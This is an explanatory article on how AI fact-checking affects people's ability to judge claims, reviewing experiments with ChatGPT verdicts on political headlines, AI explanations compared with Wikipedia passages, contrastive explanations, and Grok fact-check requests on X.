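# When AI fact-checking makes people worse at judging claims

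## How AI help can lower a person's accuracy

AI fact-checking means using an AI system to judge whether a factual claim is true. The system is now usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and answers in ordinary language, such as the model behind ChatGPT. People ask these models about claims in private chats and, on some social platforms, in public replies. Researchers have tested how this affects people's own judgement by asking them to rate claims with and without the AI's help. In several of these experiments, the help made some judgements worse.

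A wrong answer from an AI fact-checker can mislead someone who would have judged the claim correctly alone. For example, *Believe it or not* (Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues, 2018) tested an early fact-checking system on a claim that someone billed a five-year-old boy for missing a birthday party, which journalists had checked and rated true. A reader who half remembers the story might be inclined to believe it, but change her mind if a chatbot says it is false and adds that such stories often turn out to be jokes. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) measured a loss of this kind. ChatGPT labelled four of 20 true political headlines false, and belief in those four was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who saw its answers than among people who did not.

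### What an AI fact-check contains

The main part of an AI fact-check is the verdict, the AI's label for the claim, such as true, false or unsure. Most systems add an explanation, text the AI writes to justify the verdict. Some also show evidence, meaning search results, passages or quotations from sources, without the AI's own reasoning. A fact-check may also include a confidence level. The system that Nguyen and colleagues built could show 80% confidence that a claim was true, above a table of the news articles that figure was based on.

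A chatbot's reply usually mixes explanation with evidence, so the two are easy to confuse. A reader can check the evidence by opening a source and seeing whether it supports the verdict. But the explanation comes from the same system that produced the verdict, so if the verdict is wrong, the explanation will probably support the wrong answer, and may be fluent.

For their experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots designed to give fairly complete answers. Each was instructed to open with a label (true, false or unverifiable), keep the answer under 300 words, cite at least three sources and close with a follow-up question. Answers on social platforms are often less complete. On X, a user who doubts a post can tag Grok, the platform's AI assistant, and ask "is this true?"; the answer then appears in the thread. Wack and Warren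 (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such queries from January and February 2026. The median answer arrived after 59 seconds. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link that the reader could follow up, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave only a verdict.

People often ask AI chatbots to fact-check claims on X. *@Grok Is This True?*, a preprint on fact-checking by LLMs on the platform, counted 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. (A later version, which Wack and Warren cite, puts the count at 1,555,275.) Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found a higher share, 17.8%, in a sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025. About four in five prompts in that sample were replies to something already in a thread,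 so the person asking has usually just read the claim and may have formed a view of it. Other people can read the answer too, although Bobek and colleagues found that few typically do.

Because nobody else sees a private chat, surveys are the main guide to what happens there. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people in its international survey used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. A third of those users asked chatbots to assess how reliable a news source was, which is similar to checking a claim but not the same. Among chatbot users, 44% trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. In the 27 markets where the survey asked about it, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source. Only about 9% of people in those markets used chatbots for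 news, so a little under half of those users said they did this.

### Truth discernment

If people believe fewer false claims after receiving AI help, that doesn't by itself show the help worked, because they may believe less of everything. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, therefore recommend measuring how well people tell true content from false. The usual measure is truth discernment, the share of true claims a person believes minus the share of false claims they believe.

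Suppose a reader judges 20 true and 20 false claims. The table shows her answers without help and two ways they might change.

| | True claims believed | False claims believed | Truth discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 30 points |
| More sceptical of everything | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 30 points |
| Better at telling them apart | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 50 points |

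Both changes cut false beliefs from six to two, so they would look equally successful if only false beliefs were counted. But the sceptical reader has also given up four true beliefs, which leaves her discernment unchanged. If she rejected all 40 claims, her discernment would fall to zero.

Accuracy is the share of claims a person judges correctly. When there are equal numbers of true and false claims, it equals (1 + discernment) / 2. The reader without help and the sceptic both have an accuracy of 65%, and the reader who has become better at telling the claims apart has 75%. A ten-point fall in discernment is therefore a five-point fall in accuracy, which matters when comparing an experiment that reports discernment with one that reports accuracy. The formula doesn't hold when the numbers of true and false claims are unequal. If 36 of the 40 claims were false, someone who rejected all 40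 would have 90% accuracy but no discernment.

Doubting true claims is a large part of the problem. Wack and Warren distinguish "incorrect acceptance", believing an inaccurate post, from "incorrect rejection", doubting an accurate one. They cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news, and survey experiments in which fact-checks and media-literacy lessons made people more doubtful of both true and false information. Of the 19,042 posts in their own data that Grok labelled true or false, it labelled 51.4% true. When Wack and Warren ran a sample of the posts through Perplexity, its verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. That is decent support for Grok's verdicts, although Perplexity could share some of Grok's mistakes. If the 51.4% figure is roughly right, an assistant that only made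 people warier would make their judgement worse on about half the posts they asked about.

### Following the AI too much or too little

Discernment groups claims by whether they are true, but seeing what the AI contributes requires grouping them by whether its verdict is correct. The verdict is correct for AI-right claims and incorrect for AI-wrong claims. Each group can contain both true and false claims.

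Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. It is measured by how far accuracy on claims the AI got wrong falls below the unassisted baseline, which is people's accuracy on the same claims without AI help. The baseline is needed because some people would have misjudged those claims anyway. Underreliance means misjudging a claim when the AI's verdict was correct.

Both feed into a person's overall score. If p is the AI's accuracy, the share of claims on which its verdict is correct, then:

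assisted accuracy = p × (accuracy on AI-right claims) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on AI-wrong claims)

The reader in the earlier example judges 65% of claims correctly on her own, and for simplicity we assume she does equally well on AI-right and AI-wrong claims. With an AI's help, she judges 80% of the AI-right claims and 35% of the AI-wrong claims correctly. Her overreliance is 30 points, the drop from 65% to 35% on AI-wrong claims, and underreliance accounts for her errors on the other 20% of AI-right claims. If the AI is right 80% of the time, her assisted accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 35% = 71%, six points better than without it. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, her assisted accuracy is 62%, and she would do better alone. Her break-even accuracy, the AI accuracy above which its help makes her more accurate, is about 67%.

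The identity is arithmetic, so it holds in any experiment that sorts claims this way, but it does not predict how people will behave. A reader who learns that an assistant is usually right may follow it more closely, and then both of her conditional accuracies change along with p. Researchers also need to measure the baseline separately for each group, since claims that mislead an AI may be unusually hard or unusually easy for people. An assistant that can answer "unsure" adds a third group of claims, with its own share and accuracy.

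All of this assumes claims whose truth is settled, which social media posts often are not. Wack and Warren report in the later version of *@Grok Is This True?* that one version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of ratings for 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3%. Because the professionals disagreed almost as often among themselves, the 57.9% is not a measure of Grok's accuracy, p. Experiments avoid this problem by using claims that journalists or fact-checkers have already resolved, but those claims are somewhat less like the murkier posts people ask about.

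### Three meanings of "lower accuracy"

Saying that AI help lowers accuracy can mean that, averaged over all the claims in a test, people are less accurate with the help than without it. This happens to the reader above when the AI is right 60% of the time. The result depends on both the help and the test, because a different selection of claims would change p.

Lower accuracy can also mean that people do worse on the claims the AI gets wrong. This is overreliance, and it can occur even when accuracy improves on average. For example, with the more accurate AI, the same reader is six points better overall but 30 points worse on the claims the AI gets wrong. Whether the overall gain is worth it depends on how much harm the mistakes do, and the reader cannot tell in advance whether the AI will be wrong about a given claim. People judging alone make different mistakes, whereas He and colleagues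 found that their chatbots gave highly consistent verdicts on a given headline from one user to the next. A wrong verdict from a widely used assistant would therefore tend to push many people towards the same error.

Lower accuracy can also mean that people do worse later, when the AI is gone. Someone who has asked a chatbot about every doubtful headline for a month may have judged those headlines very well but become less able to judge the next one unaided, or she may have learned something from the answers. Researchers can't tell which from scores collected while the AI's verdict is on the screen. They have to test people without the AI, before and after a period of use, and compare them with others who had no help during that period.

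### What researchers found before chatbots

Wrong AI verdicts were a concern before LLMs were used for fact-checking. Nguyen and colleagues asked 113 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge five claims. Everyone saw the headlines and sources of relevant news articles. About half also saw a model's predictions of how reputable each source was and whether each article supported or denied the claim. The model read articles correctly about 70% of the time, but its errors were clustered. One false claim was that the golfer Tiger Woods was serving a suspension after failing a drug test. Many of the articles denied it, but the model misread eight out of ten, probably because its training data contained many articles supporting some other claim about Woods. People's errors roughly followed the model's. Each wrong prediction raised their error (a coefficient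 of 0.076, p = 0.014), and each correct one lowered it by somewhat less (0.053, p = 0.064). Five claims are too few to draw much from the difference between those coefficients, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have copied the model to finish faster. In a second experiment, people who could override the model's predictions with sliders scored slightly higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.166).

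Warning labels can mislead in the same way, even without an explanation. When a label wrongly marks accurate content as misinformation, people trust that content less. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect. The term comes from research on eyewitness memory, in which people who were warned that a report contained errors discarded accurate details along with the false ones. Labels can also affect unlabeled content. People may take false content for true when it carries no label, according to evidence cited by He and colleagues. This is called the implied truth effect.

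## ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 political headlines

In March 2023, DeVerna and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT's answers help people judge political news. They expected truth discernment to improve, but their results, published in PNAS in December 2024, showed no improvement on average. People became less accurate about true headlines that ChatGPT called false and about false headlines it was unsure about. Short fact-checks written by people, which the team added to the experiment in 2024, raised discernment by 18 points.

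### How the experiment worked

The survey company Qualtrics recruited 2,159 US adults, with quotas to match the population in gender, age, race, education and party. Everyone saw the same 40 real headlines in random order, laid out like Facebook posts with a picture. Twenty were true and 20 were false, with half of each set favouring Democrats and half favouring Republicans.

About half the participants, the belief group, answered yes or no to whether they believed each headline. The rest, the sharing group, said whether they would consider sharing it online. DeVerna and colleagues asked separate groups because thinking about whether a headline is true can change people's willingness to share it.

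Each group had four conditions, with between 241 and 311 people in each:

- **Control:** people saw only the headlines, so their answers give the unassisted baseline.
- **Forced AI check:** ChatGPT's reply appeared below every headline.
- **Optional AI check:** people could choose, headline by headline, whether to see the same reply.
- **Human fact-check:** a short fact-check appeared below every headline. Participants did not learn who had written it.

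The researchers opened a new ChatGPT session for each headline, said they had seen the claim that day, and asked, "Do you think that this is likely to be true?" They left out the publisher's name and asked about each headline once, on 25 January 2023. Participants saw a screenshot of the reply, so they couldn't ask follow-up questions.

### What ChatGPT answered

ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, calling three true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13. It never called a false headline true, so the experiment can't show what happens when an AI does.

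ChatGPT's accuracy depends on how one counts its "unsure" replies. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the belief data, counts them as wrong and gives an accuracy of 52% (21 of 40). Leaving them out gives 84% (21 of 25). Both figures are for a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has since withdrawn. DeVerna called it "now outdated" in an interview for Dolan (2025), *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*.

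The choice of headlines probably explains much of the gap between ChatGPT's results on true and false headlines. All the true headlines dated from August and September 2022, but the model's training data ended in 2021 and it could not search the web. DeVerna and colleagues call this the "breaking news problem". Most of the false headlines with known dates were older. They were also easier to reject, since 17 of the 20 came from sites that the human fact-checks describe as satire or fiction. One reported that Donald Trump was threatening to sue the Founding Fathers, which ChatGPT could dismiss by pointing out that they were dead. It could not use general knowledge in this way to confirm a real court ruling from the previous summer.

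Three of the researchers labelled each ChatGPT reply "true", "false" or "unsure" and went with the majority. Their agreement was good but not perfect (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, where 1 is full agreement). Participants saw only ChatGPT's paragraph, not the label. Similar replies could get different labels. Asked about a judge ordering Senator Lindsey Graham to testify in Georgia, ChatGPT replied that it was not aware of any such recent ruling, which the researchers labelled unsure. They labelled as false its reply to a headline that Trump had promised to pardon some Capitol rioters, which said that as of 2021 he had made no recent public statements about pardons.

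### The average effect

In the control condition of the belief group, discernment was about 39 points, equivalent to 70% accuracy. With the forced AI check, it was 4.5 points lower, equivalent to a drop in accuracy of a little over two percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.61 after correction for multiple tests), and the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 0.9. For these headlines and replies, a fairly large loss therefore remains possible, while a gain of more than about a point is unlikely. The lack of a significant effect is not evidence that the replies were harmless.

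The optional AI check barely changed discernment (−0.3 points, with an interval from −5.5 to +5.0). In the sharing group, where discernment means the percentage of true headlines people would share minus the percentage of false ones, discernment in both AI conditions was within a point of the control condition. Neither partisan fit between participant and headline nor people's attitudes towards AI made a clear difference to these averages.

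### Why the human fact-checks did better

The human fact-checks raised belief discernment by 18.1 points (interval 12.0 to 24.0) and sharing discernment by 9.0. Each one opened with "The above claim is True" or "The above claim is False", and that verdict was correct for all 40 headlines, while ChatGPT gave the correct verdict for 21. Because of this difference in accuracy, the experiment can't show that people trust or understand human fact-checkers better than AI.

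The human fact-checks also differed from ChatGPT's in that they were short and usually commented on the publisher's reliability. The researchers had withheld the publisher's name from ChatGPT. Reviewers of the paper asked for the human fact-check condition after the main experiment was over, so Qualtrics recruited its participants between March and June 2024, a year after the control group. The researchers therefore didn't randomly assign people between these two groups, and some of the events in the true headlines may have been better known by 2024.

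Accuracy could still explain much of the gap between the human and ChatGPT fact-checks. Almost all of the human fact-checks' benefit came from true headlines, which ChatGPT usually failed to confirm. Human fact-checks raised belief in those headlines by 15.6 points, but belief in false headlines hardly changed, even with the word "False" printed underneath. The human fact-checks' clearer wording probably helped too. On the three true headlines that ChatGPT did confirm, belief rose by only about 5 points, which was not significant, and one of those confirmations began "It is possible that President Biden has made statements". To separate the effect of the source from that of accuracy, researchers would have to show people the same text attributed to each source, or include some human fact-checks that were wrong.

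The human fact-check condition is more useful as a measure of how much correct, clear verdicts can help. Participants who saw the right answer below every headline had a discernment of about 57 points, or 79% accuracy, and still misjudged eight or nine of the 40 headlines. People can rely too little on a fact-check that is always right, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

### Where belief became less accurate

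DeVerna and colleagues broke down the average result by whether each headline was true and what ChatGPT had said about it. They had not committed to specific predictions for this exploratory analysis before collecting the data. Belief in the headlines changed significantly for two of the five groups, both times in the wrong direction.

Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points (interval 6.9 to 18.7). These are the experiment's AI-wrong claims in the strict sense, so the fall directly measures overreliance. Belief fell even though a careful reader could have worked out that ChatGPT could not know whether the headlines were true. Three of the four replies mentioned its knowledge cutoff, and the instructions had told participants that the headlines were recent.

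Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9.12 points (interval 1.7 to 16.4).

In the paper's supplement, a regression that adjusts for age and education gives slightly different figures. Weighting each estimate by its number of headlines shows how much each group contributed to the overall change in discernment.

| Headlines | Number | Change in belief (points) | Contribution to discernment (points) |
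|---|---|---|---|
| True, called false | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| True, unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True, called true | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| False, called false | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |
| All | 40 | | −4.5 |

The largest contribution comes from the 18 headlines that ChatGPT correctly judged false. Its verdicts should have lowered belief in them, but belief was 2.9 points higher than in the control condition. This increase is probably noise. A follow-up comparison in the supplement gives it a p-value of 0.014, but with a standard error of only 1.0 point. The main regression, which accounts for similarities among answers from the same person or about the same headline, gives the same 2.9 points a standard error of 3.0 and a p-value of 0.34. DeVerna and colleagues left the result out of their main text because the raw averages did not support it. It seems safe to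 say that the 18 correct verdicts did not measurably reduce belief in false headlines, so there was no benefit to offset the harm elsewhere.

The drop in belief in true headlines that ChatGPT called false is much better supported, since it appears in both the raw averages and the regression. But it is based on only four headlines. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty from sampling people, so other people would probably react similarly to the same four headlines. It doesn't account for the small number of headlines, and a different four might have produced a drop of 5 points or 20. The result for unsure replies is weaker still, because it is based on two headlines, both unflattering to Trump's supporters, and its interval starts not far above zero.

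In the sharing group, the forced AI check raised willingness to share by 11.1 points for the three true headlines that ChatGPT called true, and by 9.8 points for the two false ones it was unsure about.

### Why an "unsure" reply might raise belief

ChatGPT's "unsure" replies were not neutral, although such a reply should leave a reader's belief roughly unchanged. One of the two false headlines said that a Trump voter wanted Taco Bell shut down for being "too Mexican". ChatGPT replied that someone with racist views might want this, that it was hard to tell without more context, and that such a sentiment would be discriminatory. The reply gave a reason the story could be true before it raised any doubts, so a reader already half inclined to believe the headline could easily take the reply as a cautious yes.

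Participants may also have taken "possible" to mean that a headline had passed the check, because ChatGPT described most of the false headlines as unlikely or highly unlikely to be true. This would resemble the implied truth effect. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed 5,271 people 12 true and 12 false headlines, and marked half of the false ones as disputed for some of them. People who saw the warnings rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than the control group did. A missing warning could mean either that nobody had checked the headline or that a checker had approved it. When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as true, in a second experiment on sharing, the effect disappeared. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 40 headlines, so DeVerna's participants had few "true" verdicts to compare with "possible" ones.

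Treating "unsure" as "probably true" would have worked well on these headlines, since 13 of the 15 with unsure replies were true. Someone who disbelieved whatever ChatGPT called false and believed everything else would have judged 34 of the 40 headlines correctly (85%), compared with 70% for people without help and 79% for people with the human fact-checks. Participants therefore failed to use a good deal of the information in ChatGPT's replies. They could hardly have been expected to find this rule, because nobody told them which of their answers were right.

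Belief in the 13 true headlines that got unsure replies from ChatGPT rose by only about one point. This is some evidence against the implied truth explanation, which predicts a rise for those headlines too. The wording of the two unsure replies to false headlines may be the better explanation, but two headlines are too few to settle it.

Other research points in the opposite direction. In *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, Park and colleagues (2021) found that people can take the label "Lack of Evidence" to mean that a claim is false. People may react differently to an AI's uncertainty depending on whether they see a bare label like this, which draws attention to what is missing, or a paragraph beginning "It is possible that", which draws attention to what might have happened.

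### People who chose to see the answer

In the optional condition, participants in the belief group looked at ChatGPT's replies to an average of 21.6 of the 40 headlines. Few people were near that average. Across the belief and sharing groups, about half looked at nearly all the replies (36.7 on average) and the other half looked at only a handful (7.5 on average).

People were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT correctly labeled false when they chose to see its reply than when they did not. They were also 28 points more likely to believe a false headline it labeled uncertain, and 17 points less likely to believe a true headline it labeled false. In the sharing group, people were between 29 and 39 points more willing to share a headline when they chose to see the reply, whatever the verdict.

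Participants chose when to look at ChatGPT's verdicts, so being told that a headline was false may not be why they were far more likely to believe it. People can reject a headline they find absurd without asking ChatGPT, but they have a reason to check one they are tempted to believe. The checked headlines would then have had more believers even if the verdicts changed nobody's mind. Most people also looked at either nearly all the verdicts or very few, so the comparison is largely between two kinds of people. Those who looked at nearly all of them may also be more credulous, or keener to share headlines.

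The forced condition suggests how much of this is selection. There, chance decided who saw the replies, and the same correct "false" verdicts came with a rise in belief of at most 2.9 points, compared with 29 in the optional condition. DeVerna and colleagues say that the opt-in comparison does not identify causal effects. They do think it shows some people disregarding accurate fact-checks they had asked to see, which is plausible because many participants read that a headline was probably false and then said they believed it. The optional condition does test the causal effect of offering the replies, and offering them did not change discernment overall.

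### How far the results reach

The participants were a more select group than the quotas suggest, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The researchers had told participants beforehand to answer "yes" to a headline saying that the sky is yellow. Between 50% and 67% failed in the conditions with a recorded failure rate. The results therefore describe people who read instructions closely and remember them. People who skim might ignore ChatGPT's replies, or read only the first few words and miss the caveats.

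In 2024 DeVerna and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same 40 headlines again and made it choose between "true" and "false". It judged 25 correctly, or 26 when it also had to give its reasons. The number of true headlines it called false rose from four to 13 (12 with reasons), and it called two false headlines true. Removing the "unsure" option mostly turned unhelpful answers into wrong ones, and wrong answers had reduced belief most in the main experiment.

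Newer chatbots can look up recent events, which removes the main reason this one failed on true headlines, but that doesn't make them reliable. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 later models on more than 6,000 political claims and found that web search brought only moderate gains. Chatbots did help people on average in an experiment by He and colleagues, who suspect that three differences from the 2023 experiment explain the contrast: their chatbots could search the web, their headlines were all recent, and their participants could converse with the chatbot instead of reading a screenshot. They changed all three at once, so their experiment can't show which mattered. Like DeVerna and colleagues, they found that wrong verdicts shifted people's beliefs.

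## AI explanations compared with reading the sources

DeVerna and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT that could not look anything up, and none of their participants read sources. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT passages from Wikipedia to work from, and compared people who read its explanations with people who read the passages. Both groups judged about three-quarters of the claims correctly, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claims, and the explanations took less than half as long to use as the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who saw only the claims.

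### How the experiment worked

Si and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and put 16 in each of five conditions. Everyone judged 20 claims as true or false, rated their confidence and wrote a few words about how they had decided. The conditions differed in what appeared with the claim:

- **Claim only:** nothing else, which gives the unassisted baseline.
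- **Passages:** the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant.
- **Explanation:** a short paragraph from ChatGPT giving its verdict and the reasons for it.
- **Contrastive explanation:** two paragraphs from ChatGPT side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.
- **Passages and explanation:** the ten paragraphs together with ChatGPT's explanation, which cited them.

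The claims came from *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021), which collected them through a game played by Google employees. A player wrote a true or false claim about a random Wikipedia page. Other players then had to pick the false claim out of a pair against the clock, and lost points to the writers for every hint they took. Writers scored best when people reached the right answer slowly, so they had a reason to make claims difficult but fair. As a result, some of the wording is odd. In one claim, the American judge Charles Evans Hughes dies in Massachusetts and then goes to New York "to be submerged in soil". Si and colleagues selected 200 of these claims, half true and half false, all with evidence spanning at least two sentences of Wikipedia.

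The ten passages for each claim averaged 188 words each, nearly 1,900 words in total. They contained every sentence needed to judge the claim in 81.5% of cases and none of those sentences in 7%. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, received the same passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly. Without them it judged 59.5% correctly, so most of its improvement over chance came from the passages. The experiment therefore compares reading the evidence with reading an AI's account of the same evidence.

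### What the average hides

Overall accuracy was 59% for people who saw only the claim, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. Both improvements over the claim alone were statistically significant (p = 0.0018 for passages and 0.00015 for explanations), but the one-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. People worked much faster with explanations, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 minutes with passages, or about 59 claims an hour compared with 24.

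The results look different when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was correct. The table applies the same split to the conditions without a ChatGPT verdict, so each column compares people on the same kind of claim.

| What people saw | Accuracy on AI-right claims | Accuracy on AI-wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
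| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

On claims the AI got wrong, people who saw its explanations did worse than chance. They scored 14 points below the baseline, which is the measure of their overreliance on the AI, and 19 points below people who read the source passages.

If two people each judge 100 claims and ChatGPT is right about 78 of them, the one who reads explanations gets about 68 of those 78 right, plus 8 of the other 22. The one who reads passages gets 62 and 12. Their totals, 76 and 74, are nearly the same because the explanation reader gets six more right when ChatGPT is right but four fewer when it is wrong. If the AI were right less than about 70% of the time, the passage reader would get more claims right overall. But 14 of the explanation reader's 24 mistakes repeat ChatGPT's, compared with 10 of the passage reader's 26.

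The fall from 87% to 35% overstates the damage, because the claims ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people. Compared with the claims it got right, people without any help did 12 points worse on them, and people with passages did 25 points worse. This is probably partly because ChatGPT made more mistakes when the search had missed a necessary sentence, and passages also helped people least on those claims. Comparing results with the baseline on the same claims accounts for the difference in difficulty.

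The evidence for the drop from 49% to 35% with explanations is weaker than Si and colleagues suggest. They call the drop significant but print no p-value. Each person judged only four or five claims that the AI got wrong, so individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points in both groups. With that much variation, a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.10, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 31 points to a gain of about 3. (The p-values in the paper appear to be one-sided, which would bring this one just under 0.05.) The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that explanations are worse than passages when the AI is wrong, with a 19-point gap and a p-value of about 0.03, but weaker evidence that they are worse than no help.

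Larger experiments since then have had similar results. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictitious LLM. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers contained plausible errors that the researchers had asked a model to invent. Participants had either the whole article, three retrieved paragraphs or an LLM's explanation. Average accuracy was again similar (86%, 83% and 81%), and people with explanations were again the fastest. But they accepted 86.5% of the answers when only 70% were correct. Together with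 their accuracy, this implies that they caught about 40% of the wrong answers, compared with about 80% for people with paragraphs and 74% for people with the whole article. With 54 people in each condition, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, Irons and colleagues' explanations were more one-sided than a normal fact-check. Their prompt told the LLM to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, while the instructions told participants that a different AI would check the answer. The good results for retrieved paragraphs apply more readily to fact-checking, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) likewise found that trained raters who saw only the evidence lost no accuracy on examples the AI got wrong.

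### Arguments for both sides

A single explanation gives the reader one case to accept or reject. Si and colleagues thought that also showing the opposite case might make people weigh the two instead of copying the verdict. To produce these contrastive explanations, they gave ChatGPT the same ten passages and asked it separately to explain why the claim was true and why it was false.

Contrastive explanations removed the overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was 56%, compared with 35% with ordinary explanations (p = 0.009). But when the AI was right, their accuracy was only 73%, compared with 87% (p = 0.008), and the AI was right on more than three times as many claims as it got wrong. Weighting the two figures by the number of claims gives an overall accuracy of about 69%, which is lower than with either ordinary explanations or passages. When the AI was wrong, accuracy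 was only two points higher with contrastive explanations than with passages, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One false claim shows why people lost accuracy. The claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in major league history, with 2,326 wins. He ranks fifth. ChatGPT wrote that he was third when it argued for the claim and fifth when it argued against it. Both arguments gave the same number of wins and cited Wikipedia, so readers who didn't have the passages or know a lot about baseball had no good way to choose, and some chose wrong.

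Other bad arguments were easy to spot. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by treating proposals for future missions as proof that other spacecraft had already been there, and by saying that having 14 known moons contradicted having more than 13. A reader can reject both arguments without a source. In the Torre case, however, ChatGPT had made up a fact, and readers can't tell a made-up fact from a real one by how it is written.

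The most common reason people gave for their choice was that one side was more convincing (41.8% of written reasons). In another 26.9%, they noted that both sides gave the same answer. For example, one false claim concerned "the only verified original sled prop" from *Citizen Kane*, and ChatGPT wrote in both arguments that there was more than one sled. When instructed to refute a claim, ChatGPT sometimes wrote that it was true instead. Readers could then tell that it had no good case for the other side, but they can't rely on a more capable model to make this so obvious.

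Unlike the ordinary condition, the contrastive one also included an opposing argument and gave no single verdict. Either difference could have reduced overreliance. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the opposing argument by itself in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question GPT-3.5 freely and ask for its answer, but half of them first read its arguments for both options. When the researchers had put the questions directly to the model beforehand, it had answered three of each person's four correctly.

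People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and they were more accurate when it was wrong (p < 0.001, in an exploratory analysis). An opposing argument seems to help even when people can still get a verdict. Overall, their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but they had not improved on their first guesses significantly more. Their stated probabilities also matched how often they were right less closely.

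### Adding the passages to the explanation

One possible remedy is to show people the AI's explanation and the source passages together, so that they can check one against the other. When Si and colleagues tested this, accuracy stayed at 87% on claims the AI judged correctly and was 43% on claims it judged incorrectly. The 43% was 11 points lower than with the passages alone and eight points higher than with the explanation alone. The eight-point difference was not significant (p = 0.15), although the paper's introduction lists the combination among the methods that significantly reduced overreliance.

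People given both the explanations and the passages seem to have read the passages. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people who had only the passages, and most wrote that they had based their judgement on the passages. If so, they should have done about as well on claims the AI got wrong as people who never saw an explanation. Perhaps people who have just read a verdict search the evidence for support. But with 16 people in each group, the 11-point difference could also be noise.

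On the weighted figures, the combination has the highest overall accuracy of the five conditions, at about 77%, but copying ChatGPT's verdict every time would have scored 78%. The experiment therefore showed no sign of complementarity, where people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. Participants with explanations rejected many correct verdicts and accepted most of the wrong ones.

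### How people noticed wrong explanations

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who had only its explanation still reached the right answer about a third of the time. The most common reason they gave, in 40.7% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For instance, ChatGPT called the claim about Charles Evans Hughes false, then reported that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant wrote that the explanation sounded as if it was "actually agreeing with the claim". Most of the other correct answers came from personal knowledge or guesswork. These percentages are based on small numbers, since the explanation group can have made only about 25 correct judgements on claims ChatGPT got wrong, and about ten of those would have involved a contradiction.

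People who agreed with ChatGPT when it was wrong often said its explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted from the passages, even if the quotation or reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the subject and so trusted the AI. They spent about as long on claims the AI got wrong as on those it got right, so a wrong explanation does not seem to have made them stop and think.

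Participants who also had the passages used them to catch errors in 63.5% of cases, and used contradictions in 15.9%. But the passages could also confuse them. One false claim was that the Bee Gees went on tour 11 times. ChatGPT correctly answered that the evidence didn't support this and listed nine tours, but one participant, who found only a couple of tours in the passages, judged the claim true.

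Personal knowledge did not always help. When people who saw explanations rejected a correct verdict, 46.4% of their reasons were something they thought they knew or a guess. One person who had toured Alcatraz seemed to remember hearing about a music room for well-behaved inmates, but the claim was false. In another 25% of cases, ChatGPT had reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, and the reader rejected the verdict along with the reasoning.

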